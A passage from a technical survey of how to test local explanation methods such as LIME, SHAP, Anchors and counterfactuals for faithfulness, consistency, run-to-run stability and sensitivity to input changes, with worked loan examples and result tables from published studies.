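The ranking that starts with debt wins at k = 1 because high debt causes the largest drop of any single change, but it loses at k = 2 because late payments cause no further drop once debt is high. Its average drop is even lower than the 0.63 of its reverse order, so the test makes it look backwards, even though the ranking correctly identifies the features whose individual loss would hurt the applicant most.

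The test's result also depends on the replacement values. Han and colleagues found that different methods scored best when they replaced features with zero and when they added noise. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) replaced top-ranked features with their averages and correlated the sizes of the scores with the changes in output. For neural networks, SHAP's average correlation was 0.63 under the standard procedure and 0.62 under a protocol-aware one, while LIME's fell from 0.28 to −0.07.

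Many altered inputs could not exist. Burger added random noise to five numerical features of the Adult data and found that 73% of the altered records broke a physical rule, such as that a capital gain can't be negative. Preserving the correlations between features made no difference. Most people in the data have zero for both capital gains and capital losses, so symmetrical noise makes each figure negative about half the time and at least one of them negative about three quarters of the time.

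Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, argues that testing on altered inputs makes it unclear whether the explanation or the model has failed. In one example, an image network labels a photograph as an indigo bunting, and LIME attributes this label mostly to the bird's body. The network still predicts a bird when the body is removed, so the test counts against LIME. Akhavan Rahnama blames the network for responding badly to a strange image. This seems only partly right. If faithfulness means agreement with the model's behaviour, a faithful explanation has to match that behaviour even when the model responds badly. However, the network's behaviour on images with the body removed may reveal little about how it handles ordinary photographs.

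Some researchers avoid strange inputs by removing the features from the data and retraining the model, but then they are testing a different model. Others replace a network's weights with random ones and check whether the explanation changes. This detects methods whose explanations don't depend on the model's weights, but it requires access to those weights, and an explanation that changes may still be wrong.

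### Comparing with a known answer

Yalcin and colleagues built datasets in which they knew the right explanation. They generated strings of symbols from a set of rules and labelled a string positive if one rule had produced enough of it. For example, the string 11000000 consists of four pairs. If a string is positive when more than two of its pairs are 00, the right explanation is the six zeros. They trained random forests on such strings and counted how many of each method's top-ranked symbols belonged to the right explanation. SHAP scored 26% higher than LIME on average in one experiment and 49% higher in another with a larger alphabet. They used TreeSHAP, which uses the trees' internal structure, so the results are only weak evidence about KernelSHAP.

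The explanations also scored better when the forest was more accurate, with correlations of 0.62 for SHAP and 0.46 for LIME. More complicated rules may have been harder both to learn and to explain. Another possible reason is that the ground truth describes how the researchers made the data, so a faithful explanation of a forest that has learned something else will score poorly. Yalcin and colleagues reduced this problem by scoring only correctly classified strings, but a forest can classify a string correctly without using the rule that generated it.

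In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, the labels depend on features A and B, which are correlated with C and D. A model can predict the labels accurately from C and D alone. An explanation of that model that names C and D is faithful, but it would fail a comparison with the data's ground truth, which is A and B.

To prevent this, Agarwal and colleagues generate well-separated clusters of data with independent features, and choose at random which features determine the labels in each cluster. They prove that any accurate model trained on such data must follow the ground truth. Akhavan Rahnama disagrees, pointing to a cluster whose nearest decision boundary depends on a feature that the ground truth treats as irrelevant. Both may be right, since the feature may make no difference inside the cluster, while a large enough change in it moves the input out of the cluster and changes the prediction.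 LIME's default copies and SHAP's background records both extend beyond one cluster, so either method could score lower for detecting this effect.

The alternative is to test explanations on a model simple enough that the right feature scores can be read from its formula. Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, did this on 20 tabular datasets with logistic regression and naive Bayes, two classifiers whose log-odds are a sum with one term per feature. For logistic regression, the right score for a feature is its weight times its value. They compared the feature rankings from LIME and KernelSHAP with the right ranking, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order.

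| Model and scaling of the data | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| logistic regression, standardised | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| logistic regression, scaled by minimum and maximum | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| logistic regression, robust scaling | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| naive Bayes, standardised | 0.55 | 0.40 |

A much simpler method did better than both on the standardised data, scoring 0.55 and 0.63. It replaces one feature at a time with values from other records and averages the change. Results also varied widely between datasets. For logistic regression on standardised data, SHAP's correlation ranged from −0.30 on insurance records to 0.90 on banknotes.

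This study is now mostly of historical interest, partly because the answer it treats as correct, w·x, measures only a feature's effect compared with a value of zero, whereas SHAP compares the feature with its average. This mismatch can't explain all of SHAP's results, because standardising sets the averages of numerical features to zero and SHAP still did better with robust scaling. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues propose the test as an early check, arguing that a method that fails on simple models is unlikely to succeed on complicated ones. That is reasonable as long as the method and the correct answer use the same reference point.

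The choice of similarity measure can also change the result. On the standardised data, LIME came first on two measures that compare the sizes of the scores. Similarity measures can differ widely on the same pair of explanations. For example, LIME's weights for the toy loan model are (0.300, 0.287, 0.287) at one kernel width and (0.300, 0.307, 0.307) at another. Their cosine similarity is above 0.999, which is almost perfect agreement, but their rank correlation is −1 because income moves from first place to last.

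### Testing anchors and counterfactuals

The natural way to test an anchor is to measure its precision again on fresh inputs that satisfy the rule. The inputs should be fresh because the search chose the rule for its high estimated precision, and that estimate is often too high by chance. The test also needs enough inputs. If 95 out of 100 get the same prediction, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 0.89 to 0.98. If the rule covers 1% of inputs, finding 100 that satisfy it takes about 10,000 fresh records.

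Precision needs a baseline too, because on very imbalanced data even an empty anchor can reach the threshold. If the fresh inputs come from the same artificial sampling as the search, the test will repeat any mistake caused by unrealistic combinations of feature values. Testing on real records avoids this, although an anchor can then pass by naming features that are merely correlated with the ones the model uses, as in the earlier lender example.

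To check whether a counterfactual is valid, query the model once with the record the person will see, after any rounding and after turning codes back into categories. A method's validity is the share of its counterfactuals that get the desired outcome. A program that discards its failures will always score 100%, so a more useful measure is the share of people for whom it found a valid counterfactual.

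Plausibility requires separate checks, such as counting how many counterfactuals break a known rule (for example, by giving a negative number of working hours) and measuring how far each one lies from real data. Burger's version of the distance check is for altered inputs but would also work for counterfactuals. It measures the distance from an input to its ten nearest training records and flags the input if that distance is greater than it is for 90% of a separate set of real records, so it flags about one real record in ten by design. Neither check can show that a particular person could make the change.

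### Consistency and sufficiency

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose two measures that can be applied, with some adaptation, to all four methods. Both treat an explanation as a claim about other inputs. Suppose an image classifier labels a landscape "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra". Other images that receive this explanation should also get the label "savannah", which is consistency. So should every other image that contains a zebra, even if its own explanation mentions a baobab tree, which is sufficiency. If e(x) is the explanation for input x, then

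consistency at x = P( f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x) )

sufficiency at x = P( f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) applies to x′ )

Here x′ comes from the population on which people will use the model. Averaging over all x gives a score for the whole method.

Consistency and sufficiency can differ greatly. Suppose the toy lender explains every approval with "low debt" and never gives that explanation for a refusal. Everyone who receives the explanation is approved, so its consistency is 1. But if all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, half of the people with low debt are refused, so its sufficiency is 1/2.

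| Method | Consistency | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | always 1, for exact scores | unclear, because a list of scores doesn't specify whom else it applies to |
| LIME | can be below 1 | unclear for the same reason |
| Anchors | needs estimating | the anchor's precision |
| Counterfactuals | needs estimating | share of closer inputs that keep the original prediction |

SHAP is perfectly consistent because its scores and the base value add up exactly to the model's output. The base value is the same for everyone, so two people with identical scores must have the same output. This is another test that a method can pass by construction. Giving the whole difference to income, as in the earlier example, would also be perfectly consistent, and so would an explanation that only repeated the prediction.

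LIME has no such guarantee. Dasgupta and colleagues used a model that outputs 1 when two features have the same sign. The inputs (2.5, 0.5) and (−2.5, 0.5) get different predictions, but LIME gave both the same explanation, with a weight of 0.44 for the second feature and none for the first. The explanations matched because LIME was explaining each input's predicted class, and a positive second feature favours that class near both inputs. A reader who also knows the predicted class would not be confused, so the example matters less in practice.

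For anchors, sufficiency is the same as precision if both use the same population. For counterfactuals, Dasgupta and colleagues point out that calling x′ the closest input to x with a different prediction implies that every closer input has the same prediction as x. We can test this by sampling inputs closer to x than x′ is. If any has a different prediction, the search missed a smaller change.

### How much data these measures need

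To estimate consistency, Dasgupta and colleagues take a sample of inputs. For each input, they find the others in the sample with the same explanation and calculate the fraction that also have the same prediction, then average these fractions. They estimate sufficiency the same way, but compare each input with the others to which its explanation applies. In both cases, an input with no others to compare it with counts as zero, so explanations that appear only once lower the estimate.

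They prove that the mean squared error is at most ε if

n ≥ R · (12/ε) · log(3/ε)

where R is the number of different explanations that the method can give. The formula is very cautious. With 2,048 explanations and a typical error of 0.1, so that ε = 0.01, it requires about 14 million inputs. In their experiment with a decision tree that had 2,048 leaves and explained itself perfectly, about 4,300 inputs were enough for the estimate to reach 0.9, when the true value was 1. Either way, the fewer distinct explanations a method gives, the easier it is to check.

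No amount of data is enough to estimate consistency and sufficiency if every explanation is different. One method might give each of infinitely many inputs its own explanation, while another pairs inputs with opposite predictions and gives both members of a pair the same explanation. Consistency and sufficiency are both 1 for the first method and 0.5 for the second. But a finite random sample will almost certainly not contain both members of any pair, so nobody can use it to tell the methods apart. The same problem arises with real data. When Dasgupta and colleagues explained the sentiment of film reviews by highlighting every word, their estimates of both measures were 0, although the true values are 1 by definition.

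Two inputs almost never get identical SHAP scores, so the obvious remedy is to round the scores before comparing them. When Dasgupta and colleagues did this on the Adult data, their estimate of consistency depended mainly on the form in which they compared the explanations.

| Form of the explanation | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| original scores | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| rounded down to one decimal place | 0.95 | 0.77 |
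| signs only | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| order of the features only | 0.15 | 0.04 |

SHAP's true consistency is 1, so the 0.02 is low because few explanations occurred more than once. The higher figures should also be compared with a baseline. If three quarters of people get one prediction and a quarter get the other, roughly as in the Adult data, giving everyone the same explanation scores 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625.

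The baseline also matters in an experiment where the best method changed with the population. Dasgupta and colleagues split the Adult test records into two groups, randomly assigning 75% of people who earned no more than $50,000 to the first and 75% of those who earned more to the second. Anchors had the highest consistency in the first group, at 0.934, and SHAP explanations rounded to one decimal place had the highest in the second, at 0.885. If the predictions roughly followed actual incomes, about 90% of the first group got the same prediction, and a constant explanation would have scored about 0.82. The second group's predictions would have been split almost evenly, so a constant explanation would have scored about 0.5. SHAP's 0.885 is therefore more impressive than Anchors' 0.934. The experiment supports checking faithfulness on the population where people will use the explanations,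 and again if that population changes.

A method's settings also matter. Dasgupta and colleagues used two precision thresholds for the anchor to explain one prediction, that a 38-year-old man working in farming or fishing earned no more than $50,000.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Test records to which the anchor applies | 7,438 | 1,690 |
| Sufficiency | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Test records that received this same anchor | 2,364 | 53 |

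The stricter anchor is slightly more reliable but applies to fewer than a quarter as many people. One of its three conditions is about the survey's sampling weight, which would mean nothing to the man. The looser anchor already had a sufficiency of 0.95, because the threshold is only a minimum. Across the whole dataset, raising the threshold increased sufficiency but produced a larger number of distinct anchors, which made the estimates less accurate.

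### Testing without a known answer

For most models in use, no one knows the right explanation. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) borrows a technique from software testing for programs whose correct output is unknown. The technique checks whether outputs relate to each other as they should. For instance, shifting a feature with a large score should change the prediction more than shifting a feature with a small score by the same amount.

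One study trained 85 models on each of two datasets and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best. That left 16 models of Californian house prices and 27 of wine quality. The study then explained 50 test inputs with SHAP and LIME, shifted each feature by the same amount, and compared the ranking of the scores with the ranking of the changes in output.

| Test | SHAP, housing | LIME, housing | SHAP, wine | LIME, wine |
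|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the changes in output | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Top feature mattered no more than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Ratio of the top two scores didn't match their effects | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

Random scores had a rank correlation of about zero, so both methods captured some real information. The results depended much more on the dataset than on the method, and Spieker and colleagues attribute the poorer results on wine to its eleven correlated chemical features. The last row is a reason not to read much into the sizes of scores, even when their order is right. Between 26% and 33% of the features that the methods rated as irrelevant still changed the prediction or the explanation noticeably when shifted.

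LIME's lead on housing is weak evidence that it is more faithful, because equal shifts test how sensitive the output is near the input, which is close to what LIME's weights estimate. SHAP scores measure the difference from a background, and the earlier impossibility theorem shows that they need not reveal local behaviour. The white-box study from 2021 also put LIME ahead on standardised data, but it used a different definition of the correct answer. Take a linear model with weights of 2 and 1 and an input whose values are 0.1 and 3. The second feature ranks first under the 2021 test, because its weight times its value is 3, compared with 0.2 for the other feature. The first feature ranks first under the 2026 test, because an equal shift in it moves the output twice as far.

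Spieker and colleagues also used their many models to check disagreements. When SHAP gave two models different top features, each model should have been more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model was. This was not the case for 76% of such pairs on housing and 66% on wine, so many of the differences may come from SHAP rather than from the models. LIME gave nearly all the models the same top feature. The models may have agreed, or LIME may have hidden their differences, and the test can't distinguish the two.

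### A minimum set of tests

All the tests below need only queries to the model and a set of real records. For attributions, a random ranking of the features provides a baseline. The way features are altered should match the question being asked, with small changes for a question about small changes, and typical values in place of the applicant's values for a comparison with a typical applicant.

| Output | Minimum tests | Report with the result |
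|---|---|---|
| LIME weights | fit on new inputs, both close to the explained input and over the whole neighbourhood; PGI and PGU | skill against a constant prediction; share of impossible inputs |
| SHAP scores | the exact sum, as a software check only; PGI and PGU for several values of k and at least two ways of replacing features | background data; results for a random ranking |
| Anchor | precision on fresh real records that satisfy the rule | number of such records; coverage; share of all records with the same prediction |
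| Counterfactual | a query on the exact record shown to the person; known rules and distance from real data; a search for closer inputs with a different prediction | distance measure; share of people for whom the method found nothing valid |

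## Testing whether a repeated run gives the same explanation

The faithfulness tests score one explanation at a time. To measure run-to-run stability, we keep the input, model and settings fixed, change only the random seed, and compare the explanations.

### Where the randomness comes from

LIME's explanations can vary between runs because it generates the altered copies of the input at random. Feature selection can then turn a small difference in weights into a large difference in the explanation, because it decides which of two features with similar weights appears. *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) adds that the lasso, which LIME often uses for this step, tends to select spurious features early.

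KernelSHAP can involve two random draws, the sample of feature subsets and the sample of background rows. Users easily overlook the second because they often draw the rows once and reuse them in every run.

Anchors can give different explanations on repeated runs because it estimates each rule's precision from a sample of model queries. If a rule's true precision is 0.94 and the threshold is 0.95, Anchors needs about 1,500 queries for the estimate to fall below the threshold in 95% of runs. The search also accepts any candidate whose estimated precision is within a set tolerance of the best, so different runs can choose different first conditions for the rule.

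A counterfactual search may start from a random point or use random perturbations, as DiCE does. Trying every possible change, as we did for the toy loan model, involves no randomness.

Differences between runs of LIME or SHAP are sampling error, but two runs of Anchors can return different rules that are both correct. For example, for the toy lender's applicant with high debt and late payments, one run could return "high debt" and another "late payments".

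### How many queries it takes to separate two features

The variance of a sampled attribution falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of samples. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, proved this for a modified, unbiased version of KernelSHAP and saw the same pattern in the original. The typical error therefore falls as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many samples. They explained one census prediction 250 times and found that nearly all of the error in the original KernelSHAP was random variation rather than bias, so more samples bring the scores closer to the correct values.

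Whether the remaining error matters depends on the gap between the features' weights. At LIME's default width, the approved applicant's weights are 0.300 for income and 0.287 for low debt, a gap of 0.0132 before rounding. If LIME samples n copies instead of using all eight cases, the gap varies between runs with a standard deviation of √(V/n), where V, calculated from the eight cases, is about 0.122.

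| Altered copies | Standard deviation of the gap | Runs that rank debt above income |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.022 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 12% |
| 5,000 | 0.005 | 0.4% |

To get the order right in 95% of runs, LIME needs

n = V · (1.645 / gap)² ≈ 1,900 copies

where 1.645 is the point that a standard bell curve exceeds 5% of the time. Half the gap would need four times as many copies. Low debt and no late payments have exactly equal weights, so their order is a coin toss in every run, however many copies LIME makes. The honest result is a tie.

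The same arithmetic applies to background data. With all eight kinds of applicant as background, SHAP attributes 0.1875 to debt and 0.15 to income. If the user instead draws 40 background rows at random from those eight kinds, about one sample in six reverses the order of the two features, even when SHAP evaluates every subset of features exactly. Reducing that to one in twenty takes about 126 rows.

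### Measures of agreement between runs

Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) proposed two measures in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*. One of them, the Variables Stability Index (VSI), compares the lists of features selected in different runs. For each pair of runs, it divides the number of shared features by the length of a list, then averages over all pairs. Many other studies use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either list. If two lists of five share four features, the VSI is 0.8 and the Jaccard index is 4/6, or 0.67.

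Neither measure reflects the order of the features, and both should be compared with a baseline. Visani and colleagues kept seven features out of 20 in their credit example, and choosing seven at random on each run would give an average VSI of 35%. If LIME keeps every feature, the VSI is always 100%.

The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) compares feature weights across runs. It puts a 95% confidence interval around each weight in each run, calculates the share of pairs of runs in which the intervals for the same feature overlap, and averages that share over features. A low CSI shows that the weights vary more than the formula for the intervals predicts. However, very noisy weights can still produce a high CSI, because two correct 95% intervals for the same quantity overlap about 99% of the time, however wide they are. The standard deviation of each weight is therefore worth reporting as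 well.

A more recent measure, k-stability, concerns the order of the features. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* proposes running a method many times, drawing a smooth curve of the scores each feature received, and measuring how far the curves overlap. The distance between two curves is

d = 1 − (area under both curves) / (area under either curve)

so it is 0 for identical curves and 1 for curves that don't overlap. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number of top features for which every pair is at least a chosen distance apart, which the study set at 0.9. For bell curves of equal width, this means that the average scores must be 2.67 standard deviations apart. If the scores vary independently, a single run would then reverse two such features about 3% of the time.

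A low k can also mean that features really are equally important. SHAP with an all-zero reference gives the approved applicant 0.30, 0.25 and 0.25, so k cannot exceed 2, even if the calculation is exact. In such cases, testing whether a group of top features stands apart from the rest can be more useful. For LIME on data about customers who leave a company, the top six features formed a separate group for about 60% of inputs, and the top four did so for about 30%.

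### What repeated runs have found for LIME

Zhou and colleagues used LIME 100 times to explain a random forest's prediction about one breast tumour. The model had 30 features, and each run used 1,000 perturbed copies of the tumour's data. LIME reported five features each time, but only three appeared consistently. They then compared the top-ranked features across 20 runs. The Jaccard index was 0.61 for the top feature alone and 1.0 for the top two, so the same two features always ranked highest but their order varied.

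Agreement was much worse for a neural network that predicted sepsis from 25 measurements over 24 hours. LIME treats these as 600 separate features. The index for the top feature was 0.37 for one patient and 0.31 for another. With 1,000 copies, LIME has fewer than two for each weight it might have to estimate.

For other predictions, repeated runs give similar explanations. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 50 times on a forest trained to imitate COMPAS, a tool for scoring defendants' risk of reoffending, and LIME consistently picked the same five features. They also built data in which different features mattered in different regions. In some regions, LIME kept selecting the features that divided the regions instead of the ones that mattered locally, so more runs would not have revealed the error. They tried sampling closer to the input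 in one region, and there LIME found the right features.

In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) found that the top 20 patches from repeated LIME runs on images had a Jaccard index of about 0.4 at the default kernel width of 0.25, even with more than 2,000 copies. They attribute this to how LIME weights the copies. In their formula, removing one patch cuts a copy's weight to e⁻¹⁶, or about one ten-millionth, and with 20 patches a typical copy lacks ten. Almost every copy therefore has negligible weight, so LIME's penalty on large coefficients dominates the fit and pushes all the coefficients towards zero.

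### Comparisons with SHAP, DiCE and Anchors

The 2026 k-stability study ran LIME, SHAP and DiCE 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four tabular datasets, with random scores as a baseline. These are its results for a random forest, as shares of the inputs.

| Dataset | SHAP at least as stable as LIME | LIME at least as stable as SHAP | DiCE no more stable than random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churn | 100% | 0% | 96% |
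| Diabetes | 100% | 0% | 34% |
| Heart disease | 74% | 36% | 64% |
| Mobile | 96% | 16% | 82% |

The first two columns can add up to more than 100% because of ties. SHAP was also mostly steadier than LIME on the other three model types tested. On Churn and Diabetes, SHAP's scores hardly changed between runs, probably because the sample budget covered all or nearly all the subsets of features. The study gave every run the same background data, which removed one of SHAP's two sources of variation. The result supports using SHAP when there are few features and the background is fixed, but it doesn't establish a general advantage.

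The stability comparison between LIME and KernelSHAP looks different with more features. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* ran both methods with ten random seeds on business process records. Its stability measure, VSI, compares the smallest sets of top-ranked events that were enough to reproduce the prediction, rather than the events' scores. KernelSHAP ran out of memory on 12 of the 22 datasets. On the other ten, it was more stable than LIME on five with a neural network and on six with boosted trees. On the three of those ten with more than 300 event types, KernelSHAP's VSI for the neural network was 0.23 to 0.34, compared with 0.77 to 0.83 for LIME.

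The k-stability paper singles out Mobile as the dataset where DiCE came close to random, although the table shows a higher figure for Churn. Because k-stability needs a score for every feature, the study tested DiCE as a source of attributions, not the counterfactuals it was designed to produce. Software usually derives such scores by counting how often each feature changes across a set of counterfactuals. For the toy lender's approved applicant, a search that returns one of her two nearest counterfactuals at random would give debt the whole score in some runs and zero in others, though every counterfactual would be valid. A test of the counterfactuals themselves would record how often a run finds a valid one, how far it is from the original input, and which features it changes.

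In *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018), Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues ran Anchors ten times on the same input and compared the features in the resulting rules. The average Jaccard index ranged from 0.53 to 0.79 for a neural network and from 0.32 to 0.70 for a support vector machine, with the lowest figures on German credit data. Their own method, LORE, scored between 0.69 and 0.87 on the same models. The result is dated and comes from a paper promoting a rival method, and the index counts two equally precise rules as a disagreement if they use different features. A better test would also measure each rule's precision and coverage on new records, to distinguish equally good alternatives from failed searches.

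### Making LIME more stable

The simplest remedy is to make more copies, and S-LIME works out how many. Each time LIME is about to add a feature, S-LIME compares the two leading candidates by ĉ₁ and ĉ₂, which measure how closely each one tracks the part of the output not yet explained. It accepts the leader if

ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ > 1.645 · √(2V/n)

where V is now the variance of the difference between the candidates for a single copy. The 2 is there because the current run and a future run both contain sampling error. If the gap is too small, S-LIME calculates z, the gap divided by the square root, and starts again with n · (1.645/z)² copies. If we apply the same rule to the weights for income and debt, 1,000 copies give z ≈ 0.847, so S-LIME would ask for about 3,800. That is twice the earlier figure of 1,900, which only required one run to be right.

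On the breast tumour, S-LIME raised the Jaccard index to 1.0 for the top one, two, three and four features, and to 0.85 for the top five. It could use up to 10,000 copies, ten times as many as LIME, and up to 100,000 for the sepsis model. S-LIME needs a limit because it would otherwise keep sampling forever when two features tie.

Tan and colleagues instead change how LIME draws its copies. Their GLIME-Binomial draws copies near the input more often and weights them all equally, which converges to the same explanation as LIME with fewer copies. They report stable results with 200 to 400 copies at the default kernel width. But if the experiment followed their formula exactly, each patch would disappear only about once in nine million draws, and nearly every copy would be the original image. Runs based on identical copies will agree whether or not the explanation is informative. They also found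 an improvement at wider kernels, which is more convincing.

*OptiLIME* (2020) searches for the settings that give the most stable explanations while keeping a good local fit. It does this by changing the kernel width, which can also change the neighbourhood the explanation describes. Bayesian LIME estimates a probability distribution for the weights, which shows how uncertain they are, but the user has to choose a prior, as Zhou and colleagues point out.

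DLIME removes the random draw. It groups the training records into clusters and fits the surrogate to real records near the input, so every run gives the same answer. The user needs access to the training data, and Visani and colleagues warn that the fit may be poor where there are few records. Rerunning the method can no longer reveal this error, because the explanation doesn't change between runs.

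### Making SHAP more stable

KernelSHAP's scores can vary less between runs, for the same number of queries, if each sampled subset is paired with its complement. If KernelSHAP samples the subset containing only income, it also samples the one containing everything except income, so every feature is present in exactly half of the sampled subsets. Covert and Lee proved that, for their unbiased version of KernelSHAP, pairing never increases the variance of any single score, even after counting the extra queries. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves a benefit for KernelSHAP itself and gives an example in which 256 samples were enough for very accurate estimates on average. The SHAP package already uses pairing.

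Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, also changed which subsets to sample. Their method, Leverage SHAP, picks a subset size with equal probability, then a random subset of that size. With 12 features, 18% of its draws contain one or eleven features, compared with 36% under KernelSHAP's usual probabilities, so it samples the middle sizes more often. Its average error was about half that of the SHAP package, and the number of queries needed for its accuracy guarantee grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

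With a stopping rule, the user doesn't have to guess how many samples to take. Covert and Lee stop when the largest standard deviation among the scores is a small fraction, such as 1%, of the range between the highest and lowest scores. *shapr* applies this to several predictions at once, adding subsets until the median across predictions meets the threshold. Up to half of the predictions may still miss it, so someone explaining an individual refusal should check the ratio for that applicant. If the user only needs to know which features are in the top k, *SHAP@k* (2023) uses confidence intervals to find them with a stated probability. This can take fewer samples because it doesn't have to rank the features within the top k.

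The user can calculate SHAP values exactly, without sampling subsets of features, if the model has few features or is a tree model that works with TreeSHAP. But neither exact calculation nor better sampling of subsets removes the variation that comes from choosing background rows at random. To measure that variation, the user has to draw new rows and run SHAP again.

### Why a fixed seed doesn't solve the problem

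A random seed is the number that starts a computer's sequence of random draws. Fixing it makes LIME draw the same copies every time, so the explanation repeats exactly, but it is no more accurate than before. In the loan example with 1,000 copies, about 12% of seeds put debt above income. If a lender fixes one of those seeds, every rerun will give the same wrong order, and someone who checks only for repeatability won't notice the error.

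Fixing the seed is good practice for reproducing a particular result, but to test stability the user should also run the method with other seeds and report how much each score varies and how often the top features change. The k-stability study got similar results with fewer than 50 runs, although five runs made the features on Mobile look more clearly separated than they were. For KernelSHAP, the user should also draw new background rows with each new seed if the original rows were a random sample.

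## Testing the effect of small changes to the input, the encoding and the model

Rerunning a method with new seeds shows how much an explanation varies when the input, encoding and model stay the same. In practice, though, a clerk may round an income, an analyst may group ages into bands, or a bank may refit its model. To test the effect of such a change, we make it deliberately, explain the prediction again and compare the two explanations. Comparing them takes some judgement, because sometimes the explanation should change.

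### Measuring sensitivity to the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed the measure that most later work starts from. If e(x) is the list of scores for input x, the measure is

L(x) = the largest value of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ for any x′ within a distance ε of x

This is a local Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the explanation changes near x. A large value means some tiny change to the input moves the scores a lot. For categorical data, where tiny changes don't exist, the maximum is taken over real records within distance ε.

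LIME and SHAP gave similar explanations for neighbouring points when the model was linear, but quite different ones for some neighbouring points when it was a small neural network. Across the experiments, the model-agnostic methods were less stable than gradient methods. The search for the worst-case neighbouring point x′ used only 40 evaluations for LIME and SHAP, compared with 200 for the others, which should have made LIME and SHAP look more stable, if anything. Gradient explanations could also change sharply. A barely visible change to a photograph of a dog moved the predicted probability from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but produced a very different gradient explanation.

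Random variation between runs can greatly inflate this measure when the two inputs are close together. If rerunning LIME on an unchanged input moves its weights by 0.01, that noise alone contributes 0.1 to the ratio when the inputs are 0.1 apart, and 10 when they are 0.001 apart. LIME also discretises numeric features into ranges by default, so two applicants who earn £1 less and £1 more than the boundary of a range can get different explanations, even for a linear model.

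### When the explanation ought to change

The best value of L(x) is usually not zero. For the model f(x) = x², the slope at x is 2x, so a correct report of the slope changes at a rate of 2 everywhere. A method with L(x) = 0 everywhere would report the same slope for every input and be wrong for almost all of them.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider models that are themselves unstable, such as an image classifier that relies on background noise that matters for only some images. They suggest that someone debugging the model needs to see the noise, whereas someone who wants to learn about the subject of the data needs an explanation that ignores it, and may need one that is more stable than the model. This second kind of explanation could be useful, but it is less faithful to the model.

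Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, argue that an explanation should vary wherever the model's behaviour does, so they compare the change in the explanation with three other changes. Each measure takes the worst case over nearby inputs with the same predicted class, and higher values mean less stability.

| Measure | Change in the explanation, divided by |
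|---|---|
| Relative input stability | the percentage change in the input |
| Relative representation stability | the percentage change in the model's internal representation |
| Relative output stability | the change in the model's raw output |

The change in the explanation is also a percentage, so that methods with different units can be compared. However, a negligible score that moves from 0.001 to 0.002 then counts as a 100% change. The second measure requires access to the model's inner workings, so only the first and third can be used on black-box models.

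The third measure can give a correct explanation a bad score. Suppose a model adds two features, and an input moves from (1, 2) to (1.01, 1.99). The output is still 3, but SHAP scores relative to an all-zero reference correctly move from (1, 2) to (1.01, 1.99). The measure then divides the change in scores by the tiny constant it uses to avoid dividing by zero, so the result is very high. A low value is reassuring, but evaluators should look at the two explanations before treating a high value as a fault.

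Using a wider neighbourhood can make an explanation more stable. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that the explanation from C-LIME, a continuous version of LIME, can't change faster than G/(2σ), where G is the model's steepest gradient and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. Doubling the width therefore halves the limit. But a wide neighbourhood can hide what the model does near the input, as when Kopper's wide kernel reversed the sign of a slope.

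### Two comparisons with opposite results

Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond single-model XAI*, compared LIME and SHAP with DeepLIFT on the same neural networks. DeepLIFT works only on neural networks, because it passes the difference between the output and a reference output backwards through the layers. To make realistic neighbours of each record, the researchers moved its numerical values about 5% of the way towards those of a typical record from a nearby cluster, and changed each categorical value with a probability of 5%. They kept the neighbours whose prediction was unchanged and averaged the rank correlation between each neighbour's explanation and the original's.

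| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Bank | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| Cancer | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| White wine | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.93 |

Vascotto and colleagues excluded LIME and SHAP from the rest of their study because of these results. The gap is large, but its cause is unclear. LIME and KernelSHAP use random sampling and DeepLIFT doesn't, and the comparison gives neither their settings nor the correlation between repeated runs on an unchanged record. Using 1,500 feature sets per explanation on another model of the Adult data, Patel found a correlation of 0.997 between KernelSHAP runs and 0.944 between LIME runs. More samples might fix much of the problem if sampling noise caused the low figures in the table, but not if the explanations actually change that much between similar people.

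In a 2026 comparison, SHAP was more stable than LIME. Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, added random noise of about 3% to numerical features, to imitate rounding and reporting errors, and explained 20 noisy copies of each of 100 records. Their index is

stability = 1 − (average weighted change in the scores) / (weighted size of the original scores)

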